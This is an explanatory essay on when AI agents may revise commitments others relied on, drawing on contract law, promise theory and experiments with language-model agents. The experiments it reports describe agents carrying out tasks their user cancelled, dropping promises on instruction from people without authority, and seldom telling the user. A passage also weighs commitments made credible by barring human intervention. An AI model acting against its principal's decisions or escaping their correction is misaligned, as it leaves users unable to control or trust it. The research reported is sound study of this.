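# When AI agents should be able to revise commitments other agents relied on

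## What does it mean to rely on an AI agent's commitment?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for someone with little step-by-step supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model that can search, write messages and operate other software. Some now deal with people other than those they work for and make them promises, such as to place an order, hold a price or send a file by Friday. People who believe such a promise may spend money or pass up other opportunities because of it. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over when someone may go back on a promise, who may allow it and who should pay for the consequences, and the same questions now arise for AI agents.

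Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts but are still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long experiment at the AI company's San Francisco office, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to the employees for approval. The employees then brought in the goods and swapped them. Anthropic said the policy and legal frameworks for this kind of trade "simply don't exist yet".

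### An order for brackets

In this invented example, a bicycle maker buys parts through one AI agent and a machine shop sells them through another. On 1 March the bicycle maker's agent promises to buy 10,000 aluminium brackets at $5 each, $50,000 in all, for delivery in June. The shop would have to spend $12,000 on dies that fit no other product and $30,000 on metal and labour, leaving a profit of $8,000. It could instead use the same weeks for a smaller job with a profit of $3,000. On 10 March the shop's agent turns the smaller job down and has the presses refitted. On 20 March the bicycle maker's agent finds a supplier that will make the same bracket for $4.40, a saving of $6,000. The bicycle maker's agent must now either keep the order or try to change it.

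Suppose the cheaper quote had turned up on 5 March. The shop would have taken the smaller job and earned $3,000 instead of $8,000. It would have lost $5,000 while the bicycle maker saved $6,000, leaving the two firms $1,000 better off together. By 20 March the saving is still $6,000, but the shop owns $12,000 of useless dies and the smaller job is no longer available. The shop loses $12,000 instead of earning $8,000, a difference of $20,000. Although the promise hasn't changed, sending the same message fifteen days later turns a joint gain of $1,000 into a joint loss of $14,000, because the shop has acted on the promise in the meantime.

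The same sequence of events has happened between human businesses. On 28 July 1955 Star Paving, a subcontractor, telephoned a bid of $7,131.60 for the paving at a school in California. It was the lowest paving bid, so William Drennan, a general contractor, used it in his own bid of $317,385 and won the job. The next morning an engineer at Star Paving told him the price had been a mistake, and the company refused to do the work for less than $15,000. Drennan looked for a replacement for several months and paid $10,948.60. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Drennan v. Star Paving Co*, Justice Traynor (1958) upheld an award of the difference, $3,817. Drennan learned of the mistake less than a day after receiving the bid, but by then he was bound to a price that depended on it. If Star Paving had called before the 8 p.m. deadline for his own bid, he could have used another subcontractor's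 figure.

### Who owes what to whom

A commitment is an undertaking by one party to do something for another, often once a stated condition holds. The party that makes it is the promisor, or debtor in computer science, and the party it is owed to is the promisee, or creditor. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of assistants that promise things they cannot do, writes a commitment as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, in which debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x. In the bracket example, α is paying $50,000, φ is the delivery of 10,000 sound brackets, δ runs through June, and ρ would be the shop saying it no longer expects the order.

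It is harder to say who x is, because the agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose business it is doing, here the bicycle maker. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent itself as the debtor. This suits the shared office assistant the paper studies, which promises Alice to book a room and has the power to do so. The machine shop will care more about the bicycle maker, because the bicycle maker has the bank account.

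Reliance is what a party spends or gives up because it expects the promisor to keep a commitment. Traynor decided Drennan's case on a rule from the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that rule, a promise binds when the promisor should reasonably expect it to induce action or forbearance "of a definite and substantial character", when it does induce it, and when only enforcement can avoid injustice. Buying the dies counts as action, and turning down the smaller job counts as forbearance. The reliance must also be reasonable. Traynor wrote that Drennan could not have justifiably relied on the bid if he had reason to think it was an error.

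Researchers differ over how definite an agent's words must be to count as a commitment. *Empty Commitments* counts promises, offers and pledges, but not statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), suggestions, or an agent's running commentary on its next step. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, uses a broader definition, under which even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts if it is specific enough to shape a partner's expectations. Courts have been stricter where the speaker hedged. Traynor distinguished Drennan's case from an earlier one in which subcontractors had told the contractor that they were unsure of the specifications and meant only to give him "some kind of an idea to use". They had made no promise on which they should have expected him to rely. By that standard, a remark about leaning toward stone would be weak grounds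 for an expense such as buying dies. The broader definition makes sense for studying how agents coordinate, since partners do plan around hints, but as a rule about who pays, it would make agents liable for tentative remarks.

Game theorists often include enforcement in the definition of "commitment". In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back is impossible or would leave it much worse off, and they call the commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Separating the promise from its enforcement is clearer. The bicycle maker's agent has made a commitment on 1 March even if nothing will punish it for changing its mind. A commitment device is whatever makes it impossible to break the commitment or leaves the agent worse off for doing so, such as a court, a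 program, or money that a third party holds until the goods arrive (escrow).

Philosophers also disagree about whether revising on 5 March, before the shop has spent anything, is harmless. On one view, breaking a promise is wrong because of the loss to those who relied on it, so an early change of mind does almost no harm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) recounts, thought that a promise also gives the promisee "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in that one matter. David Owens, a later philosopher in the same line, argues that people want this authority for its own sake, apart from any help it gives them in planning. If that is right, the shop has a complaint on 5 March too, because the bicycle maker has taken back, without permission, a decision that belonged to the shop. This complaint is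 more intuitive between friends than between firms. For commercial agents, reliance explains most of what is at stake, though Hart's idea explains why the shop is the one that can release the bicycle maker from its commitment.

### Four ways out

People use "backing out" to mean several different things. One is release, in which someone entitled to cancel the commitment, normally the promisee, cancels it, whether or not the promisor consents. For example, the shop may tell the bicycle maker to forget the order, perhaps because another customer wants the same bracket. Wei and colleagues extend this power to anyone the promisee has named to decide and anyone authorised by the agent operator's policy.

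Renegotiation requires every party's agreement. The two agents might settle on 6,000 brackets at $5.60, which changes what both the bicycle maker and the shop owe. This can still harm a party that consents, because a shop that has already spent $12,000 on dies may accept terms it would have rejected outright on 1 March. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses another's sunk investment to force worse terms on it.

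The original agreement might instead have let either party leave by paying a fee, say $15,000. The bicycle maker could then pay and leave on 20 March without anyone's permission, and it would wrong nobody, because both sides had agreed to this right. Traynor would have respected a similar term. If Star Paving's bid had said that the company could revoke it at any time before acceptance, the court would have treated the bid as revocable.

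The bicycle maker's agent breaches its commitment if it never places the order and has no release, new agreement or paid exit. A payment that a court orders afterwards does not turn the breach into a paid exit. Star Paving had to pay $3,817, but it had never bargained for the right to leave at that price, and Drennan had to sue to get the money. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* uses a narrower term, "agreement abandonment", for cases where an agent's final action departs from its public commitment without warning, retraction or renegotiation. That term doesn't cover an agent that announces on 20 March that it will not order and offers nothing. The shop is still $20,000 worse off than if the agent had kept its word, because a warning helps the shop a lot on 5 March but much less once the dies are in the press.

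### Three reasons for wanting out

So far, the bicycle maker has found a better offer. Its need for brackets and the value of its original deal haven't changed, but an alternative has improved. If instead its largest retailer goes bankrupt on 20 March and it has no use for 10,000 brackets, then circumstances have changed, because something that happened after the promise removed the order's purpose. A third possibility is that the agent discovers it misread a stock list and the bracket fits a model the company dropped last year. In that case the agent made a mistake about something that was already true on 1 March.

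Agents do make mistakes of this last sort. In Project Deal, one participant's agent interviewed him for less than ten minutes and then bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) describes a costlier mistake. Quinn, a chatbot working for BMW Toronto, offered Zack Giacomelli $27,162.79 for his used car and booked an appointment to close the deal. An employee then called to say that the offer was invalid and the car was worth closer to $20,000. According to the dealership, the chatbot had mistaken the balance on Giacomelli's loan for the price to pay. After CBC News contacted the dealership, it reinstated the offer and he accepted.

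Early writers on promises cared about when a reason for breaking one arose. Hobbes allowed a party to refuse performance out of fear that the other side would default only if the fear came from something that happened after the agreement. He reasoned that what had not stopped a man from promising should not stop him from performing. This test is hard to apply to a mistake discovered after the agreement, because the mistake already existed when the promise was made but the party learned of it only later.

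The machine shop can't tell the three kinds of news apart, because it loses $20,000 in every case and can't see what the other agent learned. If mistakes get more sympathy, the bicycle maker has a motive to describe a better offer as a mistake. Giacomelli could check the dealership's story because the offer matched his loan balance to the cent, but the machine shop would need the other agent's logs and would have to trust that they were complete.

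### When the promisor is software

The arithmetic of the bracket deal would be the same if two people had made it by telephone, but the shop has less assurance that a promise will be kept when an agent makes it. Hammond and colleagues point out that deployers can run agents remotely and create or destroy them easily, so agents may earn little trust by default. A purchasing manager who breaks her word brings that reputation to her next deal, whereas a deployer can shut an agent down and start a copy under another name. The deployer can also retrain the agent, so that the system answering the shop's messages in June has the same name as the one that made the promise in March but gives the promise a different weight.

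The agent also owns little that a court could take. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for settling agents' deals on a blockchain, goes further and claims that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and that breach brings it no meaningful consequence beyond termination. This describes the agent fairly, but the shop is in a better position than it suggests if a solvent bicycle maker stands behind the deal. The shop is most exposed when the principal is hard to find or has no money. It would then be like Hobbes's party who performs first, with no power above the two sides to make the other perform, and Hobbes thought "the bonds of words are too weak" to ensure that. Experiments in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) give this worry some support. Agents built on language models negotiated contracts in ordinary prose, and defection persisted even when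 the contracts became easier to satisfy.

The principal can also overrule the agent, as BMW Toronto overruled Quinn. Giacomelli thought that firms which replace employees with AI "need to be honoring what that AI says". For the longer term, the dealership chose to let only human employees present buyback offers, which protects customers from a reversal because the agent can no longer make those offers.

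Engineers can instead build agents that are harder to sway than any person. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that before each operation, an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the operation respects the agreed constraints. A gatekeeping program blocks the operation if the proof is missing or fails. The other side can then rely on the agreement without inspecting or trusting the agent. *The Agent Economy* describes a simpler program that holds the buyer's payment and releases it once the seller proves that the work is complete. If the bicycle maker had put $50,000 into such a program on 1 March, the shop could have ordered its dies with much less worry.

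The bicycle maker might then have a worry of its own. Its agent may misread a stock list, so it has good reason to want corrigibility, which is an AI agent's readiness to let its principal correct, redirect or stop it. But corrigibility is a risk for the shop, which would be spending $12,000 on 10 March on the basis of an order that someone at the bicycle maker can stop on 20 March. Hammond and colleagues write that in high-stakes settings, commitments "may only be credible to the extent that a human cannot intervene", and that this gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. They also call for agents that can renegotiate fairly and transparently when circumstances change. But the shop has to decide about the dies, and the bicycle maker how firmly to bind its agent, before they know what will change or what the agent has got wrong.

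## Who can release an agent from a promise?

Early research on software agents mostly let the agent decide when to give up a commitment. In Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), an agent committed to a goal keeps pursuing it until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that it never will, or that its reason for wanting the goal has gone. Nobody else has to agree before the agent drops the goal.

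In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings kept these grounds but moved them into a separate "convention", a policy that lists when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it must then do. He wrote one sample convention for networks that can carry few messages. Under it, an agent that drops a commitment as unattainable or pointless must tell every agent that strongly depends on it, such as one that needs the output and can't get it elsewhere. If the network has room, it also tells agents that would merely have found the output useful. The machine shop has already bought its dies, so it would get a message even if the network is busy.

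Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) use a convoy of two cars in *On Acting Together* to explain why the message matters. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do his part only as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he no longer has a reason to lead and can speed off, leaving B confused. Even if both drivers are considerate, B might pull over with engine trouble and A might drive on, thinking B now knows the way. The paper proposes that a driver who privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible should take on a new goal of making sure they both know it. Each driver can then do his part without constantly checking on the other.

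This works well for a convoy because the drivers share a goal, so if the trip becomes pointless for one, it becomes pointless for the other. In a sale, the buyer and seller have different goals. Once the bicycle maker's agent finds a cheaper supplier, it no longer has a reason to buy from the shop, but the shop still wants to sell. Jennings's convention would let the agent drop the order as long as it told the shop promptly, and the shop would still be left with the loss.

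Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, question whether an agent should be free to renege because it has found a slightly better goal. They add that writing conditions into the promise doesn't prevent this, since an agent could commit on condition that nothing better turns up. They propose that the agent promise a probability, such as a 95% chance of delivering an analysis within two minutes, and then follow a plan that meets it. An agent that fails through bad luck wouldn't have broken its promise unless it had switched to a plan with a lower chance of success than it promised. This holds the promisor to a stricter duty but still gives the promisee no say in whether the duty continues.

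### The promisee's power

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh (1999) lets the promisee release an agent from a promise. Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), in which debtor x owes creditor y (the promisee) the condition p within a context group G. The group supplies the norms that govern the commitment and acts as a "court of appeals" when x and y disagree. G might be the marketplace where the agents met, or the legal system whose courts would hear the case.

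Singh distinguishes two ways of ending a commitment early. The debtor can *cancel* it if the commitment's cancellation policy allows. The commitment is irrevocable if that policy is always false, and the debtor can leave at will if it is always true. Singh expected most interesting cases to fall in between. An exit fee would be one such case, with the policy becoming true when the bicycle maker pays $15,000. The creditor or the context group can also *release* the debtor, which counts as neither success nor failure. A creditor can assign the commitment to someone else if it has the authority. If the machine shop sold its order book to another firm, the bicycle maker would have to ask that firm for a release.

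The power to release an agent from a promise belongs to the creditor, the party to whom the promise was made, even when someone else benefits. Suppose an office assistant promises Alice that it will email a report to the finance team. The finance team will read the report, but Alice can release the assistant because it made the promise to her.

Philosophers reached a similar view by asking what a promise adds to a forecast. In Owens (2006), *A simple theory of promising*, a man tells a friend that he'll probably join a demonstration, and the friend keeps him a seat on the coach. If he changes his mind after reading Saturday's newspaper, he owes the friend a warning so someone else can have the seat. If he had promised to come, a warning would not have been enough. Owens's explanation is that a promise, unlike a forecast, gives the promisee the authority that Hart described. On this account,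 an agent that follows Jennings's convention treats its promises as forecasts. It tells people when the forecast has changed, which is useful to them, but it still decides for itself whether to do what it promised.

Someone you have injured has what Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls "standing" to demand compensation, let you off paying it, or forgive you. She has this standing as the individual involved, so a passer-by can't do these things for her, although anyone may object to what you did. Darwall traces the authority to give orders in an army to the chain of command instead, so a colonel can outrank a private without having the power to forgive a debt that somebody owes the private.

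### Standing in a shared channel

Wei and colleagues turned this idea into a test for AI agents. For a commitment c that an agent has made to creditor y, they define the people with standing as

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

where π is the policy of whoever operates the agent. Standing attaches to a person and a commitment together, so Bob may have it over one of the assistant's promises and lack it over the next.

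What the person says also matters. "Don't book Maple", or a hint such as "looks like we won't need a room after all", releases the agent only if the speaker has standing. "Alice told me she doesn't need it" is only evidence of what Alice said, so the agent should ask her. Anyone may report that the room is closed on Friday, but the agent should check before it gives up. Cohen and Levesque's rule is weak here because it lets an agent drop a goal once it *believes* the goal is impossible. A colleague who can't release the agent could get the same result by persuading it that the room is closed.

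Two simpler rules are tempting. An agent could follow whoever spoke last, or it could follow whoever ranks highest. Both go wrong in ordinary situations:

| What happens after the promise to Alice | Standing | Last speaker wins | Higher rank wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | keep | keep | keep |
| Alice cancels | drop | drop | drop |
| A colleague Alice named to decide cancels | drop | drop | keep |
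| Another colleague cancels | keep | drop | keep |
| Alice's manager cancels | keep | drop | drop |
| Alice cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead | drop | keep | drop |

In the experiment, a team member asks a shared workplace assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering monitor arms when a quote arrives. The transcript already contains the assistant's promise, worded identically each time. Other people chat and ask it small questions, somebody may try to cancel, and either one or twenty steps later an automatic notice announces that the condition holds. Wei and colleagues crossed fifteen situations with eight kinds of task, three wordings, the two delays, and the presence or absence of a written policy on who may cancel, for a total of 1,440 episodes. They tuned the prompts on two kinds of task and reported results on the remaining 1,080 episodes.

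Six models were tested on them. The table gives percentages of runs, first without the written policy and then, after the arrow, with it. A run counts as "fully correct" only if the agent also tells Alice when it acts on a cancellation by her delegate or on a true report that the task is impossible.

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Carries out a released promise | Drops on the word of someone without standing | Acts on a colleague's "go ahead" after Alice cancels | Fully correct |
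|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 → 6 | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 94 → 89 | 32 → 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 → 6 | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 100 → 94 | 36 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 → 67 | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 67 → 44 | 25 → 35 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 → 28 | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 72 → 44 | 29 → 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 → 25 | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 72 → 11 | 35 → 63 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 8 → 0 | 50 → 81 |

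Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly erred by doing what Alice had told them not to do. Even after Alice cancelled the task directly, Qwen3.5-9B carried it out in 69% of runs. In its transcripts, it acknowledges the cancellation, then does the task a few turns later when the notice arrives. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol almost never did this, but without the policy they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told them to, and they seldom asked Alice. gpt-6.1-sol was more careful with indirect messages, checking with Alice in 92% of runs after a colleague's hint and in 97% after a notice from a bot.

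Some of the dropped promises were simply forgotten. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so its 61% is weak evidence of whose cancellations it accepts. One task was also flawed, because it asked the assistant to post an announcement without supplying the text. Several models sensibly asked for the text, never got it and never posted. This accounts for all of the 17% of promises that gpt-6.1-sol dropped when nobody had cancelled. Without that task, gpt-6.1-sol never forgot a promise, but it still dropped 27% when someone with no authority to cancel them said to.

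The "go ahead" result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to cancel a request. Alice calls off her request, a colleague tells the assistant to go ahead with it, and most models comply. Qwen3.5-9B acted at once in 83% of runs, before the condition Alice had set was met. The colleague had no power to revive the assistant's promise to Alice, though he could have asked for a room of his own, and the assistant would then have had a new commitment to him.

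The models also did poorly at notifying Alice, which the older conventions had treated as the minimum duty. When a delegate cancelled on her behalf, each model told her in at most 19% of runs without the policy, and gpt-6.1-sol never did. With the policy, which explicitly asks for this, gpt-6.1-sol told her in 88% of runs. These rates are probably a little high, because the language model that judged the messages was more willing than a human annotator to count them as telling her. Without the policy, four of the six models asked Alice about second-hand reports in at most 10% of runs, but with it every model asked in about half of runs or more.

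### Knowing the rule and remembering the release

An agent might make these errors because it doesn't know who may release it from a promise, has lost track of whom it promised, or has forgotten that the release happened. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations by supplying the missing information, with the written policy switched off.

One sentence stating that only the promisee or someone she names can release the agent reduced how often Qwen3.8-27B dropped a promise at the word of someone without the authority to release it, from 64% to 37%. For gpt-6.1-sol, the rate fell from 28% to 7%. The sentence barely helped models that carried out promises after being released from them. A note after every message showing the open commitment and the person it was for reduced wrongful drops further, to 10% for Qwen and 0% for gpt-6.1-sol. But it made Gemma carry out released promises more often,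 74% of the time instead of 53%. The note still listed a commitment to Alice as open after she had cancelled it, and Gemma acted on it. Adding a line that recorded the release lowered Gemma's rate to 32% and gpt-6-luna's to 3%, but Llama didn't improve.

Letting a model reason before it answers had a similar effect to using a larger model. With reasoning, Gemma carried out promises it had been released from in 9% of runs instead of 53%, but without the policy it also became more willing to drop a promise no matter who said it could. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale and reasoning help a model keep track of what has happened but don't teach it who is entitled to decide. The evidence on scale is weaker because it comes from two Qwen models that also ran on different servers at different numerical precision.

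Deployed agents don't have a researcher supplying correct notes, so the next test had five of the models keep their own ledgers. The test excluded gpt-6.1-sol because it had never carried out a released promise. Each agent could record a promise and whom it was for, and later mark it open, released, done or on hold and note who had caused the change. It saw the ledger after every message. With only the ledger to help, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of carrying out released promises fell from 67% to 6%, and Gemma's from 53% to 4%.

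The ledger also made the opposite error worse. Without a policy, the models recorded a release by someone without standing in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on the entry. Gemma's rate of dropping promises this way, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%. Without the ledger, the models had sometimes forgotten invalid releases by Alice's colleagues and so kept their promises to her.

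With both the ledger and the written policy, gpt-6-luna got 83% of episodes fully right, against 49% with the policy alone. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Four of the five models did better with the ledger and policy than with the best set of researcher-supplied notes, but those notes came without the policy, so the comparison overstates the ledger's benefit. Even so, an agent that makes promises should probably record who may release it from each one, whether anyone has, and who did, and have a rule for deciding which messages count as releases before it records them.

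### When the manager cancels

Without the written policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise every time Alice's manager directly told it "don't book it", and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 97% of runs. Rank mattered most when the message was vague. gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from the manager and in 22% after the same kind of hint from a peer. When the manager reported that Alice had cancelled, gpt-6.1-sol never checked with her.

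This isn't obviously wrong. Alice wants the room for company business, the company pays for it, and her manager speaks for the company in such matters. Wei and colleagues accept that the question has no single answer when the policy doesn't address it, and they exclude the manager's direct instructions and hints from the scores for those runs. Their written policy settles the question by denying managers the power to release an agent from a promise. Another company could grant managers that power, and on Singh's account that would be legitimate, because the context group can release a debtor too.

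A reasonable default would separate the manager's control over company resources from Alice's claim to an answer. The manager may know that the budget is gone, while Alice may know that a client is flying in on Friday. If the assistant asks Alice before dropping the promise, she and the manager can work out what to do. If the manager has the final say, Alice at least learns on Tuesday that she has no room. Asking takes only one message, and it makes a badly drafted policy less harmful because somebody finds out about the cancellation in time to object.

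When one firm's agent makes a promise to another firm, a manager can release the agent only if they work for the firm that received the promise. The owner of the machine shop can release the bicycle maker, even if the shop's agent handled the whole deal, because the promise was made to the shop and the owner speaks for it. The bicycle maker's chief executive can't do so, even though she outranks everyone else involved on the buying side. She can order her agent to break the promise, but how far an agent should obey its principal is a separate question.

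The experiment is less informative about deals like this one. All its speakers are colleagues in one invented company, and nobody loses money by relying on the assistant. Alice answers the first message about the promise immediately and truthfully, so the assistant loses almost nothing by asking her. The machine shop might take two days to reply while the $4.40 quote expires, or refuse a release it would happily give for $2,000. Even in the experiment, agents got stuck when people didn't answer. In half of the runs where gpt-6.1-sol had no written policy and received a false report that the task was impossible, it checked the report but still didn't do the task. Often it had gone back to the person who made the claim, or to the manager, and was waiting for a reply that the script didn't contain.

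## What goes wrong if an agent can back out after others have invested?

Suppose the machine shop refuses to release the bicycle maker, but the bicycle maker's agent can walk away anyway. By 20 March, the shop has bought its $12,000 dies but still has to spend $30,000 on metal and labour. Instead of leaving, the agent can offer $3.01 a bracket, or $30,100 in all. The shop loses $11,900 if it accepts and $12,000 if it refuses, so it accepts. The bicycle maker pays $19,900 less than it promised and $13,900 less than the cheaper supplier was asking.

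This problem is called hold-up. It hurts one shop directly, but more is lost when shops expect it. A shop that expects an offer of $3.01 will take the smaller job and never buy the dies, even when the order would have left both firms better off.

### A game solved backwards

Economists study hold-up with small games. The game below comes from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, in which Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) had people play it for money. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) later gave it to AI agents. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

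A seller has a unit that only one buyer wants. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer as it stands. Before selling it, the seller can spend 8 to adapt it to the buyer's equipment, which raises its value to 22. Adapting adds 12 in value for 8, so together they gain 4. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can check, so they can't write a contract that pays extra for an adapted one. After the seller decides whether to adapt the unit, the buyer names a price and the seller accepts or rejects it.

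We can find the outcome by starting with the last move, a method game theorists call backward induction. A seller that has adapted the unit and gets an offer of 1 ends up with 1 − 8 = −7 if it accepts and −8 if it refuses, so it accepts. A seller that hasn't adapted the unit also accepts 1, because an unsold unit is worth nothing to it. The buyer knows this, so it offers 1 in both cases, or even 0 if it thinks the seller will agree to that. The seller expects this, compares −7 with 1, and leaves the unit as it is. The two then share a gain of 10 instead of the 14 they could have shared.

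A fixed price of 15 doesn't help. The seller would collect 15 whether or not it adapted the unit, so it wouldn't adapt it, and the buyer wouldn't agree to pay 15 for a unit worth 10.

An option does better because it gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy at 15 after seeing the unit. The buyer would gain 7 on an adapted unit and lose 5 on a plain one, so it buys only if the seller has adapted the unit. The seller earns 15 − 8 = 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts, and each side gains 7.

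This works only if the option is firm, meaning that the buyer can't let it lapse and then make a new offer. If the option is renegotiable, the buyer lets it lapse and offers about 1 for the adapted unit instead of paying 15, and the seller accepts for the same reason as before. The contract price of 15 doesn't protect the seller, because the seller can't make the buyer pay it. A seller that foresees this doesn't adapt.

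It may be difficult to stop the parties from renegotiating an option. If the buyer let it lapse after the seller had adapted, both would prefer a sale at a price of 5 to no sale, so they would need some commitment device to prevent them from making that deal.

### People invest more than the theory predicts

Hoppe and Schmitz had 960 participants play in pairs. By backward induction, sellers should adapt only under a firm option, meaning one that can't be renegotiated. With no contract, the players took part and the seller adapted in 41.5% of pairs. That share rose to 67.2% with a renegotiable option and 90.9% with a firm one.

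A concern for fairness could explain why some sellers invest without a contract, since they may expect a fair buyer to cover their costs. It can't easily explain the rise from 41.5% to 67.2%, because once the seller has invested, a buyer with a renegotiable option can pay whatever it could have paid with no contract. A fair buyer should therefore pay the same in both cases.

Hoppe and Schmitz suggested an explanation from Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), which argues that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A court can enforce the letter of a contract but not its spirit. For example, a judge can tell whether a wedding caterer delivered the food but not whether the cake was any good. Hart and Moore assume that people willingly deliver the spirit as well when they get what they feel entitled to, and hold some of it back when they don't, which they call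 "shading". In their model, a party that gets x dollars less than its best outcome under the contract will shade enough to cost the other side θx dollars, where θ is between 0 and 1. If a contract allows any price from $9 to $10 and the buyer picks $9, the seller feels $1 short and shades enough to cost the buyer θ dollars. Fixing one price avoids the grievance but leaves the parties unable to adjust.

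In the hold-up game, a seller that signed an option at 15 may feel entitled to something near 15. If the buyer offers 1, the seller may refuse out of anger, even though it gives up 1 by refusing. A buyer that expects this will offer more, which makes adapting less risky. Without a contract, the seller has no such figure in mind.

Other experiments support the idea that people bargain differently once they have a contract. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, found much less shading under rigid contracts than under flexible ones. In a later experiment, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that contracts still act as reference points when the parties can revise them. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, found that sellers renegotiating a contract asked for markups 45% lower than sellers in an equivalent bargaining position who had never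 had a contract.

Hart and Moore also explain why price changes need some restraint. Almost every contract depends on small acts of cooperation that nobody wrote down. If a party can charge $1,000 for a glass of water whenever the other needs one, the original price means little. They note that courts are suspicious of such demands and look for an objective reason for a new price, such as higher costs or an extra service. The bicycle maker's agent would have no such reason for offering $3.01.

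### AI agents follow the theory

Yao and colleagues tested whether AI agents show the same restraint. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that had done best in Wei and colleagues' experiment on releases. They told each agent which firm it worked for, instructed it to maximise that firm's profit and gave it the full rules. The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios, such as fitting a seawater treatment unit to an aquarium's tank. Half used the original numbers and half used numbers three times as large. They added an arrangement with no contract in which the agents learned that 15 was a commonly quoted price, to see whether the figure alone had any effect. All three pairings of the models played every scenario under all five arrangements, for a total of 1,440 games.

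The percentages below are the share of pairs in which both sides took part and the seller adapted.

| Agreement | After the seller decides | Theory | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer names a price | 0% | 41.5% | 0% |
| None, with 15 as a commonly quoted price | Buyer names a price | 0% | – | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale at 15 | 0% | 23.4% | 0% (no buyer signed) |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer pays 15 or names a new price | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |
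| Firm option | Buyer pays 15 or there is no sale | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |

Sellers adapted in all 288 games with a firm option and in none of the 864 games with a renegotiable option or no contract. One Opus seller with a renegotiable option explained that the buyer would do better by declining the option and "offering about 0, which I would accept".

No seller adapted in those 864 games, so we can't tell from them what a buyer would have paid for an adapted unit, and the sellers may have been too pessimistic. Yao and colleagues therefore told new buyer agents that the seller had adapted. None offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22, and none used the renegotiable option. The researchers then had two agents play the opening stage and continued the buyer's own conversation by telling it that the seller had adapted. GPT-6.1 Sol buyers still offered almost nothing. Opus buyers offered at least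 8, the cost of adapting, in 11 of 64 cases with no contract and in 3 of 64 with the option. On average, though, neither model offered more than 1.43 extra for an adapted unit, so the sellers were right not to adapt. Offers of at least 8 were rarer with the option, although the numbers are small, whereas they should have been more common if the contract had worked as a reference point for these buyers.

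The sellers showed little sense of entitlement either. The researchers told 768 seller agents that they had adapted the unit and that the buyer was offering either 1 or half the cost of adapting, and all of them accepted. One Opus seller noted that in a one-time deal "rejecting buys no future leverage". When the researchers asked for decisions without written reasons, Opus sellers refused offers of 0 in 21 of 65 cases with a renegotiable option but in only 2 of 96 with no contract, which may be a trace of the human pattern. But refusing 0 costs the seller nothing, and a buyer can avoid the refusal by offering 1.

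The sellers made the same choices about adapting when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit. The researchers also tried describing the deal in ordinary business language with no payoff formulas, leaving out the statement that it was a one-off, having the agents act through software tools, and adding a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every seller with a firm option still adapted. Counting the original games, only 2 of the 5,194 sellers that reached the decision without a firm option adapted. One was a DeepSeek seller that expected the buyer to pay the full 22, but the buyer offered 1 and the seller accepted, losing 7.

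The agents might also have been using a shortcut, such as "adapt if the option price is higher than the cost", which happens to give the right answer with these numbers. Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that such shortcuts would fail. If the option price were 9, for example, the buyer would buy even a plain unit worth 10, so adapting would add 8 to the seller's costs and nothing to its revenue. In another scenario, adapting would have secured a sale at 21 but cost 30. Of the 185 sellers whose profit would have fallen if they adapted, 184 didn't adapt. The exception was an Opus seller that expected the parties to renegotiate the price, although the contract ruled this out.

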